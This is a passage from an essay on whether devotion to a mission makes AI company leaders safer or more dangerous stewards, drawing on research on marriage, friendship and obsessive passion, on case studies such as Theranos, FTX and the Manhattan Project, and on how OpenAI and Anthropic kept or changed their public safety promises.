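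For AI, the bigger problem is that share-price volatility measures risk to investors. Shareholders might be alarmed if a company delayed a profitable model for safety reasons and delighted if it released the model too early. The researchers also counted spending on research and development as a form of risk-taking, even though some research makes products safer.

Criminologists have looked at behaviour that harms other people more directly. In *Does Marriage Reduce Crime?* (2006), Robert Sampson, John Laub and Christopher Wimer used the life histories of 500 men who had been in Massachusetts reform schools as boys, including 52 whom researchers had traced to the age of 70. They compared periods when each man was married with periods when he wasn't, and adjusted for things that made him more likely to marry. The odds of committing a crime were about 35% lower when the men were married. For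 a man with a 20% chance of offending in a given year while unmarried, that means about a 14% chance while married.

This comparison can't fully separate the effect of marriage from a man's decision to settle down. In 2013 Torbjørn Skardhamar and Torkild Lyngstad found that Norwegian men's offending declined mostly before their weddings. A serious relationship may have changed them before they married, or they may have married because they had already changed. A 2010 study of male twins by S. Alexandra Burt and colleagues found that men who behaved better to begin with were more likely to marry, but that married men also behaved better than their unmarried identical twins, who had the same genes and upbringing.

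So marriage probably reduces crime somewhat among men with a history of trouble. It is less clear that it would prevent the kind of misconduct that matters in an AI company. A wife who wants her husband home in the evening can keep him from committing burglary, but he can still write a misleading safety report during working hours.

### Friends outside the mission

Sampson and Laub thought marriage helped partly because it took men away from the friends they used to get into trouble with. A developer might similarly benefit from seeing people who don't share the company's assumptions. Vendrov's friend could tell Vendrov was unhappy at Anthropic while Vendrov was still trying to argue himself out of the feeling.

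But a lack of outside friends may be a result of obsession as well as a cause. In *Supporting political violence*, Bélanger, Robbins and colleagues (2020) found that people with an obsessive passion for a cause were more likely to associate with radicals, and that those who did so were more supportive of political violence. Putting people into an obsessive frame of mind made them more inclined to connect with radical activists. In a further study, obsessive people were especially drawn to radical networks when their own social networks were dense, with many members who knew one another. Someone who works, lives and goes on holiday with the same dozen colleagues has a very dense network. If obsession is why a developer loses outside friends, advising the developer to make new ones may not help much.

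Lobato, García-Coll and Moyano (2022), in *Disconnected Out of Passion*, tested whether isolation and obsession go together. They asked 652 Spaniards about their passion for religion and about social alienation, using statements such as "I feel like a stranger in Spanish society". Alienation and obsessive passion were barely correlated (r = 0.06), which counts against the idea that lonely people throw themselves obsessively into a cause. But more alienated people were more supportive of political violence, especially if their passion was obsessive. Each extra point of alienation on a six-point scale went with 0.41 points more support among people with high obsessive passion and 0.22 points more among those with low.

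Few of these people cared much about religion, so the researchers asked another group to name the cause that gave their lives meaning. About two-thirds named their family, and the researchers analysed those 873 people. The pattern was similar but weaker. People with a more harmonious passion for their family were less supportive of political violence (a correlation of −0.25), while those with a more obsessive passion for it were slightly more supportive (0.12). Family life may therefore not be a simple cure for zealotry, because people can be obsessive about their families too.

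These surveys were correlational, and the combination of alienation and obsession explained only one or two more percentage points of the variation in support for violence. Feeling like a stranger in Spain is also different from having no friends. A researcher in San Francisco could have many close friends, all in AI, and still feel detached from the rest of society.

Fame and secrecy make it harder for the heads of AI companies to hear from outsiders. Altman told Forbes that he lives "in a weirdly isolated world" and fights it, because he thinks people go insane if they let a bubble form around them. *Sam Altman says his highly disciplined daily routine has ‘fallen to crap’* (Munis, 2026) also reports that strangers pitch him startup ideas while he is at the park with his son. He used to write his son letters about problems at work, but stopped when he realised that lawyers could obtain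 them in a lawsuit. Secrecy also isolates less famous staff. An engineer can tell her husband that she had a bad day, but her contract may forbid her to tell him about the test result that caused it, so he can see that she is worried but can't judge whether her worry is justified.

Outside ties can even help draw people out of extremist groups. An unnamed Palestinian general told the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman one famous story about this. In the 1970s the Palestine Liberation Organization wanted to disband Black September, the group behind the attack on Israeli athletes at the Munich Olympics. It introduced the group's members to young women and offered those who married $3,000, a flat with a fridge and a television, and another $5,000 if they had a baby within a year. When the organisation later asked the men to travel abroad on legitimate business, they refused because they feared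 being arrested and losing their families.

This story rests on one man's account, and the men also got money, homes and peaceful jobs. Family plays a smaller role in more systematic evidence. In *Why They Leave* (2017), Mary Beth Altier, Emma Leonard Boyle and colleagues analysed 87 autobiographical accounts by people who had been involved in terrorism. They more often said they left because of problems in the group, such as its strategy, its leaders or exhaustion, than because of the attractions of life outside, such as a family. But disillusioned people still need somewhere to go, and their memoirs may understate the help of relatives who took them in.

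Friends and relatives also bring people into extremist groups. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman collected biographies of more than 170 Islamist militants for *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004). Most had joined through friends or family, and about three-quarters of those whose marital status he could establish were married. Whether a tie moderates someone depends heavily on what the other person believes. In frontier AI, a spouse at the same company may be more likely to strengthen a developer's commitment than to question it.

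### When the project fails

A developer may have to admit that ten years of work were a mistake, which should be easier for someone with other things to be proud of, as Williams's remark about networks of projects suggests. The psychologist Patricia Linville called this advantage self-complexity and advised people not to put all their eggs in one "cognitive basket".

Linville measured self-complexity by having students sort traits into groups, each describing one part of their lives. Students with many groups and little overlap between them scored highest. Overlap matters because a setback in one part of life can spread to any other part that resembles it. Someone who married a colleague, for example, would gain a new role but very little protection, since a failure at work would also affect the marriage. In a 1987 study, Linville found that stressful events were less likely to leave students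 with high self-complexity depressed or ill two weeks later.

Later research has been disappointing. In 2002 Eshkol Rafaeli-Mor and Jennifer Steinberg reviewed about 70 studies and found almost no overall link between self-complexity and well-being, and only mixed support for the more specific claim that self-complexity protects people under stress. One difficulty is that having many separate roles may itself cause stress when their demands conflict. The sorting task also records how people describe themselves, so a person could list "hiker" and "uncle" without having hiked or seen a nephew in years.

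Even if self-complexity did protect people's moods, it wouldn't necessarily make them more honest about failure. Someone could feel fine about a failed safety method and still hide the results to protect their bonus. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to give people with narrow and broad lives the same evidence that a project wasn't working, and see who stopped first.

### Time away from work

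Outside ties also stop people from working all the time. Suppose Ana's colleague suggests at six on a Thursday that their team cancel the outside testing. Ana is at choir practice, so she can't agree until morning. By then she may have slept on it and remembered that the team had promised to do the testing.

Hobbies may even make people better at their jobs. In 2008 Robert Root-Bernstein and colleagues found that Nobel prizewinners in science were considerably more likely than ordinary scientists to paint, sing, act or make things. However, biographers look much harder for the hobbies of famous people, and unusually energetic people may have energy for both science and hobbies.

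Time spent elsewhere can also weaken the company's judgment. If the company settles its hardest questions late at night, colleagues like Ana will miss the discussion, and those with the fewest reasons to go home will stay. A company could employ plenty of people with full lives and still leave its riskiest decisions to people like Ben. Holding those meetings during the working day would be an easy improvement.

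One attachment can also squeeze out others. Altman told Forbes that after his son was born, anything that took up his time had to be so worthwhile that "most other things fell away". A baby may give its parents a stake in the future, but it may also leave them, for a few years, with less time for the friends who used to tell them when they were wrong.

### Dependants and silence

People who support a family can find it harder to object at work, because they would risk their family's security as well as their own. Research on health insurance, which many Americans get through their jobs, provides some evidence of this. In 1994 the economist Brigitte Madrian estimated that the fear of losing this insurance reduced voluntary departures among insured married men by about a quarter. She reasoned that the fear should matter most to men with large families, who could expect more medical bills, and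 least to men who could get insurance through their wives' jobs.

The law has since made it easier for people with existing illnesses to get new insurance, and AI researchers are so well paid and sought after that few would stay in a job just to keep their insurance. But many have most of their wealth in their employer's shares. A researcher with three children may be counting on unvested shares to pay for a house and three university educations, while a colleague who is single may find it easier to give up the shares.

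A partner can also make it easier to leave a job, as Madrian's reasoning about wives' insurance implies. A researcher whose husband teaches at the local school could resign over a dangerous launch and still pay the rent. If he also worked for her AI company and held its shares, her resignation might put both their incomes at risk, and the friends they asked for advice would mostly be colleagues.

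## What do the careers of mission-driven leaders show?

Surveys and experiments show how people feel or behave over an hour or a year, while a career can show what someone does with a mission over decades, as they gain power and find out whether their ideas work. But well-known careers are a badly biased sample, because journalists and prosecutors look hardest at people whose companies collapse. Suppose one founder in a hundred commits fraud, and devoted founders are no more likely to do so than others. Ten thousand devoted founders would still include about a hundred fraudsters, so there could be many news stories about them even though devotion didn't make fraud more likely.

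A few months before his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among "the most and maybe least successful", because they take more risks. If he was right, devoted people will appear disproportionately often in stories of both great success and failure, which is another reason for caution in generalizing from such stories.

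Individual cases can therefore show how devotion goes wrong and what sometimes stops it, but not how often it goes wrong. For each leader, it is useful to ask what the mission was, what the leader gave up for it, who could say no to the leader, and what the leader did when evidence went against the mission.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003, at 19, to run cheap and accurate blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. In *Ms. Holmes' Sentencing Memorandum and Motion for Downward Departure*, her defence lawyers, Cline, Downey and colleagues (2022), described how much she gave up for the company. She left Stanford in her second year, lost touch with friends and stopped going to family gatherings. Her brother lived within driving distance for about five years and worked with her for some of her career, but could remember only a handful of meals alone with her. She asked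 the board to pay her in shares instead of cash and never sold any. Fortune (2022) reported that her stake was worth $4.5 billion in 2014.

On this account, Holmes closely fits the description of total devotion. But her lawyers also wrote that she put all her energy into the company to cope with having been raped at Stanford, and that Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, her partner and later Theranos's president, abused her and cut her off from other people. Balwani denies this. If her lawyers were right, she did not freely choose to give up everything else.

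Few people could say no to Holmes. She was chief executive until 2018 and held majority voting control until she settled fraud charges that year, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018). Her scientists could warn her or resign, and they did both. When Theranos began testing patients at Walgreens pharmacies in September 2013, it had not validated a single test for patients on any version of its own device, prosecutors wrote in their *Answering Brief* (2023), and several scientists had already resigned. Holmes responded that she had made a promise to the customer and didn't have much choice.

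The laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, left a year later because he felt under pressure to vouch for results he didn't trust. Theranos replaced him with Balwani's dermatologist, who was unlikely to object. The new director visited the laboratory twice and spent about ten hours on the job that year.

Theranos developed 300 small-sample tests but ran only twelve of them on its own device, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Order and Amended Opinion* (2025), in which a federal appeals court upheld Elizabeth Holmes's conviction. The company ran the rest on other companies' machines and hid this from investors. Visitors thought they were watching a Theranos device test their blood, while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other machines. Holmes also added drug companies' logos to favourable reports about the device and told Walgreens that the reports were independent validation by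 those companies.

In 2016 a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, told Holmes that the devices had apparently never worked. She blamed the way the laboratory had run them. This could have been self-deception, since people who have given twelve years to an invention tend to look for another explanation when it fails. But self-deception doesn't explain why she added a drug company's logo to a report. If Holmes was sincere, she probably told herself that she was buying time until the technology worked. Meanwhile, Theranos wrongly told one patient that she was going to miscarry and another that she had HIV.

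A jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the counts concerning patients. Judge Edward Davila sentenced her to 135 months in prison. She will move to a halfway house in August 2027, according to *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026).

### FTX and the repeated bet

Bankman-Fried said he wanted to make as much money as possible to give it away. He worked very long hours and was known for sleeping on a beanbag in the office, though he also lived in a luxury penthouse in the Bahamas. He shared it with colleagues, so most of the people around him were closely tied to the company.

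In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). Cowen asked whether someone who wants the greatest total happiness should be risk-neutral, which means caring only about the average outcome and not about how widely outcomes vary. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing it, double or nothing.

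Bankman-Fried raised caveats, such as how anyone would know these were the real odds, and he never gave a plain yes. But when Cowen suggested that repeated play would wipe out everything, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round of the game multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone could defend playing again every time because it always looks better on average. Most people would refuse to play, because each round also cuts the chance of having anything left by almost half.

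| Rounds | Expected value (starting at 1) | Chance of having anything left | Amount left in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% | 2 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 26% | 4 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 3.5% | 32 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% | 1,024 |

After ten rounds, the expected value has risen by 22%, but all of that value comes from one case in about 840. A risk-neutral player would still play the eleventh round, because the odds haven't changed. Gamblers who want their money to grow steadily often follow the Kelly criterion, which for this game means staking only 2% of their money each round (0.51 − 0.49).

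Philanthropists arguably have reason to take more risk than other people. A second million dollars improves a person's own life less than the first, but a donor to a huge cause might do almost as much good with a second billion as with the first. This could justify some bold investments with the donor's own money.

FTX's customers were in a very different position. Suppose Bankman-Fried bets a customer's $100 on the same game. If he wins, the customer still has $100, and the other $100 goes to his business or his causes. If he loses, the customer has nothing. The total has an expected value of $102, but the customer's expected share falls from $100 to $51. The bet looks good only if you add up everyone's money regardless of who owns it, which a steward is not free to do.

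Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research and pleaded guilty to fraud, testified that he really was willing to take such bets. She recalled him saying he would flip a coin that could destroy the world, as long as the world would be more than twice as good if he won. She also said he did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" could be justified on utilitarian grounds. According to Ellison, when lenders demanded their money back from Alameda in summer 2022, he told her to repay them with FTX customers' deposits.

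Hardly anyone was in a position to stop him. In the interview with Cowen, he said that a known person or small group, probably one person, should make the final decision in company disputes. He had come to this view after watching colleagues disagree endlessly, and he acknowledged that it had downsides. John J. Ray III, who had overseen the liquidation of Enron, took over the bankrupt company and told the court that he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls".

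Four days before the bankruptcy, Bankman-Fried assured customers on Twitter that their assets were fine. AP (2026) reported that an appeals court upheld his conviction in June 2026, finding that he had reassured customers while moving billions of dollars for his own use and falsifying records to hide it. Reuters' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction* (2026) put the amount stolen from customers at $8 billion. He is serving 25 years. He told the appeals court that FTX had been solvent all along, according to the crypto critic Molly White, and most customers eventually got back what their accounts were worth in dollars at the time of the bankruptcy. But at his sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan compared this defence to that of a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas, wins, and expects a lighter sentence for paying it back.

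Bankman-Fried might have stolen from customers even without his views on risk, as many people with no background in philosophy have done. But those views would have made it easier for him. Most people who consider gambling with other people's savings have to overcome the feeling that they shouldn't, and he had an argument that this feeling was mistaken.

### Were they sincere?

Prosecutors thought that Holmes wanted fame and wealth. They accused her of deceiving investors by appealing to their wish to improve the world, according to Insurance Journal's *Elizabeth Holmes Should Get 15 Years’ Prison for Fraud, US Says* (2022). According to Courthouse News, her lawyer said at her sentencing that she wanted to build medical technology and pointed out that she had turned down tens of millions of dollars for her shares. Holmes told the judge, "I loved Theranos. It was my life’s work."

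The unsold shares are good evidence against simple greed, because a swindler would normally have sold them. They are weaker evidence of concern for patients, because someone who wanted to be the next Steve Jobs would also have kept the shares, and a large sale might have made investors nervous.

The evidence about Bankman-Fried is also mixed. He had supported effective altruism for years and given away a lot of money. But Ellison testified that he swapped a luxury car for a Toyota Corolla because it was better for his image. Days after FTX collapsed, he told the journalist Kelsey Piper that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. He later said he had meant companies' public-relations gestures.

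If either Bankman-Fried or Holmes was faking devotion, that case is no evidence that devotion corrupts people. But it would suggest that apparent devotion is an unreliable way to pick out good stewards, because the act convinced people who had good reason to be careful. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example on its podcast, and withdrew the endorsement in November 2022. Bill Foege, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), served on Theranos's board for four years. Even after Holmes's conviction, he wrote to the judge that she "was not interested in money".

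Sincerity can also change over time. Holmes may have started out wanting to help patients and ended up wanting Theranos to survive. If so, she began like Carla, who is devoted to a cause, and ended like Dev, who is devoted to a company. She could have worked just as hard throughout and might not have noticed the change. Judge Davila ruled that a reasonable jury could find that she and Balwani had conspired to save the company from "financial ruin".

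### The Facebook memo

In June 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a vice-president at Facebook, posted a memo to colleagues titled "The Ugly". He wrote that connecting people might lead to someone's death by exposing them to bullies, or help terrorists coordinate an attack, and that Facebook connected people anyway. Employees believed in this so deeply, he said, that anything that let them connect more people more often was "*de facto* good". He said this justified all the company's work on growth, including the "questionable contact importing practices" it used to collect users' address books.

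BuzzFeed News published the memo in March 2018. Bosworth said he didn't agree with it and hadn't even when he wrote it. He said he had wanted to start a debate, and that the memo was among the most unpopular things he had ever written at the company. Mark Zuckerberg said that he and most people at Facebook had strongly disagreed with the memo, and that they had never believed the ends justify the means. He added that Facebook had changed its mission in 2017 because connecting people was not enough by itself.

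The memo states the moral justification found in an organisational halo unusually clearly. That doesn't prove that its author believed it, since people do write things they don't believe to provoke an argument, and a company where staff can attack an executive's memo is healthier than one where they can't. On the other hand, both men disowned it only after the public had read it. According to The Verge, some employees were angrier about the leak than about the memo and suggested screening recruits for integrity to prevent more leaks.

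Facebook's actions are more informative than its executives' stated beliefs. In 2018 Reuters found that in early 2015 only two of the people reviewing Facebook posts could speak Burmese, although the site had millions of users in Myanmar. People there used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority whom the army drove out in 2017. Facebook admitted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent this use of its site.

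Facebook connected people in Myanmar much faster than it learned to protect them, as one would expect from a company that measured success by connections. But a company that cared only about advertising revenue might have done the same. Bosworth's career is also weak evidence about total devotion, because nobody has documented what he gave up for the mission. Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the votes, so he could have said no at any time, and nobody could easily overrule him.

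### Joseph Rotblat leaves the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, moved to Liverpool in 1939. His wife, Tola, was supposed to follow him, but the war trapped her in Poland, where she died in the Holocaust. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he wrote that he disliked the idea of using science to build an atomic bomb, but feared Hitler would get one first and thought the Allies needed their own to deter him. In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, at Los Alamos.

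That March, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Late in the year he learned that the Germans had abandoned their own bomb, which removed his reason for being there, and he asked to leave. Security officers showed him a file accusing him of planning to parachute into Poland and give the secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that much of it was invented, and they let him go on the condition that he not tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He told them instead that he was worried about his wife, which was also true.

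Rotblat is usually described as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project for reasons of conscience before the bombing of Hiroshima. He had asked his colleagues why they stayed. The most common reason was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought all three groups had a social conscience, but that most scientists were content to let other people decide what to do with the bomb.

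This is one man's account, written forty years later, and his colleagues might have described themselves more kindly. Ending the war with Japan was also a serious reason to continue, whatever one thinks of the bombings. Rotblat did not claim to be better than those who stayed, and wrote that he could not be sure he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

Rotblat had committed himself to stopping Hitler from having the only bomb, so his commitment could end if that danger passed. Many of his colleagues arrived with the same reason, but by the time it disappeared they had other reasons to continue. Ben, who is racing a reckless rival, could ask himself whether he would slow down if the rival gave up. If he wouldn't, the rival was never his real reason for racing.

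Rotblat's departure did not delay the bomb. He could withdraw only his own labor, and the promise of silence kept him from persuading even his friends. He had more influence later, when he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

### Smallpox eradication

The eradication of smallpox may be the best thing a devoted group has ever done. When the World Health Organization intensified its campaign in 1967, the disease was killing about two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia ten years later. Thousands of people made this possible, some by working for months in remote districts with little rest.

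They also changed their minds when they needed to. They originally planned to vaccinate almost everyone. In late 1966 Foege, the CDC doctor who later joined Theranos's board, faced an outbreak in Nigeria without enough vaccine. His team found each case quickly and vaccinated the people around it, and the outbreak ended. The campaign gradually adopted this method elsewhere.

In 1974 a huge epidemic in the Indian state of Bihar made the method look like a failure, and the state's health minister wanted to return to mass vaccination. Foege recalled in *House on Fire* (2011) that a local doctor objected, saying that when a house is on fire in his village, people pour water on that house and not on all the others. The minister gave them another month, and cases began to fall. The devoted experts were right, but they had to show results to persuade an official who had the power to stop them.

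In *Intimidation, Coercion and Resistance in the Final Stages of the South Asian Smallpox Eradication Campaign*, Greenough (1995) described how some foreign epidemiologists bullied local health officials and vaccinated villagers by force in India and Bangladesh between 1973 and 1975. One of them, Stanley Music, recalled that his teams chased people who ran away and broke down the doors of people who hid. In Bihar, a team broke into a tribal leader's house at night and held him down. The leader believed that only God could decide who fell ill, and that it was his duty to resist. After the team had vaccinated his family, he offered them vegetables from his garden, because the fight was over and they were now his guests.

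One can defend what the teams did. Smallpox killed up to a third of the people who caught it, and someone who refused the vaccine could infect neighbours who had not refused it. With only a few outbreaks left, one missed household might have restarted an epidemic. But the vaccinators themselves decided whether their coercion was justified, and the villagers could not appeal. Greenough also warned that coercion can make people resent the next vaccination campaign, a harm that a team trying to eradicate one disease has little reason to consider.

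The campaign had good safeguards against self-deception. Independent commissions certified countries as free of smallpox only after two years of searching had found no cases. The commissions did not check how the teams had treated people, though. These devoted people were highly able and could prove it, but their goodwill towards humanity did not always extend to the individuals they dealt with.

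### A founder who withdrew her claim

Leslie Dewan's career makes a useful comparison with Holmes's. In 2011 she and Mark Massie, both graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded Transatomic Power to fight climate change with a new kind of nuclear reactor. They said it could run on nuclear waste and produce up to 75 times as much electricity per ton of mined uranium as ordinary reactors. Magazines celebrated Dewan as a young visionary, and the company raised several million dollars.

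Kord Smith, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, thought the claims contradicted basic physics and asked the company to run a test, which showed that he was right. In late 2016 Transatomic published a corrected analysis, replacing "75 times" with "more than twice" and stating that the reactor could not run on nuclear waste after all. MIT Technology Review reported this in 2017. Smith did not think the founders had acted in bad faith, but he noted that they had not sought proper review of their claims early on.

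Dewan's company closed in 2018 and published its designs so that others could use them. Unlike Holmes, she had let an outsider test her central claim and then told the public it was false. Doing so almost certainly made it harder to raise money.

Dewan also had much less to lose than Holmes. Transatomic had no reactor, no patients and no famous partner waiting for a launch. Its error was in a calculation that any nuclear engineer could check, so Dewan could not have hidden it the way Holmes could hide a failing device by using other companies' machines. No one can know what either would have done in the other's place. It is also unclear how much of her life Dewan gave up for the company, so her honesty may be weak evidence about total devotion.

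### What the cases have in common

All these people had, or claimed to have, a goal that most of us would support. The strength of their commitment does not explain who behaved well, since Holmes and the smallpox vaccinators were both extraordinarily persistent. Whether such persistence is admirable or alarming depends on whether the product or treatment works.

Whether a mission can fail or finish seems to matter more. Rotblat's reason for building a bomb could disappear, smallpox could be eradicated, and a professor could check Dewan's number. But Holmes could always say the device needed more time, and Bankman-Fried could always find a reason for another bet. Bosworth's memo described a goal with no end, since there would always be more people to connect.

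Outsiders with real power also helped, but the cases are mixed on how much to rely on them. Smith corrected a false claim, but Bihar's health minister nearly stopped a method that worked. Theranos deceived investors for years despite its distinguished board. Employees' warnings achieved little when the only person who could act on them was the person they were about.

The evidence on ordinary attachments is weaker. Holmes was cut off from her family and Bankman-Fried lived with his colleagues, which fits the idea that isolation is dangerous. But Rotblat was thousands of miles from his wife when he decided to leave Los Alamos, the most independent decision of anyone discussed here, and many people with happy families stayed.

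The leaders who showed restraint also controlled much less than those who didn't. Rotblat could only resign, and Dewan ran a small company with no customers. The head of an AI company might one day have to stop a business worth billions of dollars because of new evidence against it, and none of these people did that.

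## What have mission-driven AI companies done when mission and restraint conflicted?

Joseph Rotblat gave up a job, and Leslie Dewan gave up a small company. OpenAI and Anthropic have had to decide several times whether to hold back technology worth billions of dollars. Both companies made public promises about how they would behave, so outsiders can compare their actions with those promises without guessing how devoted anyone was.

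### The case for building what you fear

The founders of several AI companies have said they are building a technology that frightens them because somebody worse will build it if they don't. In May 2015 Sam Altman told Elon Musk, in an email later made public through a lawsuit, that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They helped found OpenAI that December. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they didn't trust its leaders with the technology. Musk started xAI in 2023, although he thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will annihilate humanity, according to Pillay in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders*.

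A full recent version of the argument comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Many organisations can build powerful AI, so one company's refusal would not prevent it.
2. The danger depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models.
3. A careful company can make its own models safer. It can also get rivals to copy its practices, because those practices attract staff and customers.
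4. It has more influence over its rivals if it is ahead of them.

This argument can justify restraint, because a company no more careful than its rivals would have no reason to exist. It can also justify racing, because a careful company that falls behind loses influence. Amodei acknowledges the tension, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He denies that the "Race to the Top" he wants means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

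A simple calculation shows how the argument can go either way. Suppose a careful company is competing with a careless one. Let *p* be the chance that the careful company gets there first, *c* the risk of disaster if it does, and *r* the risk if the careless company does. The overall risk is

*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Racing makes the careful company more likely to win, but both companies then have less time for safety.

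| What the careful company does | *p* | *c* | *r* | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes its time | 30% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| Races, and the rival hurries a little | 60% | 15% | 35% | 23% |
| Races, and the rival hurries a lot | 60% | 15% | 40% | 25% |

With these invented numbers, whether racing is right depends on how the rival reacts and how large a lead the careful company has. If the careful company could slow down and still have a 55% chance of winning, while cutting its own risk to 8%, the overall risk would fall to about 20%, even with the rival's risk at 35%.

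Nobody can measure these quantities, and the people estimating them have a stake in the answer. Someone who idealises their own company will tend to underestimate *c*. If the true figure in the second row were 25%, racing would raise the overall risk to 29%.

The argument would be weaker if rivals copied the careful company's technical advances but ignored its safety practices, or if its models caused as much harm as theirs. It would also be weaker if the company mainly added another competitor. The industry's history gives some support to this worry, since OpenAI began as a safer alternative to Google and Anthropic as a safer alternative to OpenAI. Finally, the company might never slow down much, even when it had a lead or its own tests gave it reason to. Outsiders can check this last possibility most easily.

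### OpenAI's three promises

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the final stage of developing artificial general intelligence would become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building the technology first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

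OpenAI has never announced that a rival was careful enough and close enough to success to trigger its promise to help, and it competes fiercely with Anthropic. It hasn't clearly broken the promise, because it alone decides whether a rival qualifies. The promise also suits a race between two projects. With half a dozen companies near the front, helping one would leave the others still racing. Ilya Sutskever later testified that during the crisis of November 2023, OpenAI's directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. The merger didn't happen, but the discussion was the nearest thing to a test of the promise.

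In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which would try to work out within four years how to control AI far more capable than people. The company said it was dedicating 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to the team's work. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never received anything close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and said it would integrate the work across its research groups.

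Even if OpenAI had kept this promise, the team's share of computing power would have shrunk as the company grew. If the total increased tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of it. It was also unclear whether the team would get the full fifth every year or have it spread over four years. In a race, other uses for chips tend to seem more urgent than studying a danger that may be years away. OpenAI's leaders could therefore have refused each of the team's requests while still believing in its work.

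OpenAI had also capped its investors' returns when it set up a business in 2019 to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the business. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control, but it dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed that October kept the nonprofit in control, removed the caps and gave the nonprofit about 26% of the business, with a right to more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

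Altman told staff that the capped structure had made sense when it looked as though one project might dominate, but not with many strong AI companies. OpenAI also said that it needed far more capital than it had once expected. These are serious reasons, because a cap on profits doesn't benefit the public if the company can't raise enough money to make a profit. The nonprofit also kept a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. But the cap would have mattered most if OpenAI had become extremely valuable, the outcome its founders wanted to prepare for. Under the cap, an early investor who put in $10 million could have received at most $1 billion, with the rest going to the nonprofit.

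In 2018 OpenAI saw a crowded race as a reason to step aside, but by 2025 Altman was using it as a reason to remove a limit. He might have sincerely believed both, since someone who thinks OpenAI is the best steward of AI will want it to survive the competition.

### Limits on military use

Anthropic has kept some limits at considerable risk to itself. In July 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense. The department later insisted on the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Dario Amodei refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

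Amodei said in a public statement that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a full picture of anyone's life, and that current models were not reliable enough to power weapons without human involvement. He did not object to military work in general, and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence.

President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. The $200 million contract was only about 1.4% of the $14 billion in annual revenue the company was then on course to earn. The label was a bigger threat, because it could have driven away every defence contractor that used Claude.

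It is unclear whether the refusal hurt Anthropic overall, since Claude reached the top of the app store charts afterwards (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*). But Amodei could not have counted on that when he refused, so his decision is good evidence that Anthropic will keep at least some of its principles under pressure.

The two limits still allow a great deal of military work. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rates companies' safety practices, criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". They mentioned a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians. If the report is right, the refusal did not prevent a disaster abroad, though it protected Americans from surveillance.

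### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access only to selected organisations that could use it to repair flaws before attackers found them. It gave up sales, at least in the short run, to prevent harm to strangers, as one would hope of a company with goodwill towards the people its products affect.

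As with the military dispute, Mills noted that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the choice reduced its revenue. The restriction brought the company a lot of publicity, and large businesses may prefer a supplier they think is careful.

Restricting a model's release also doesn't stop its developer from using it, so a company can be cautious about what it sells while hurrying ahead with its research. Anthropic's staff could still work with Mythos, and a model that helps researchers build its successor speeds up the race even if no customer ever uses it.

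### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

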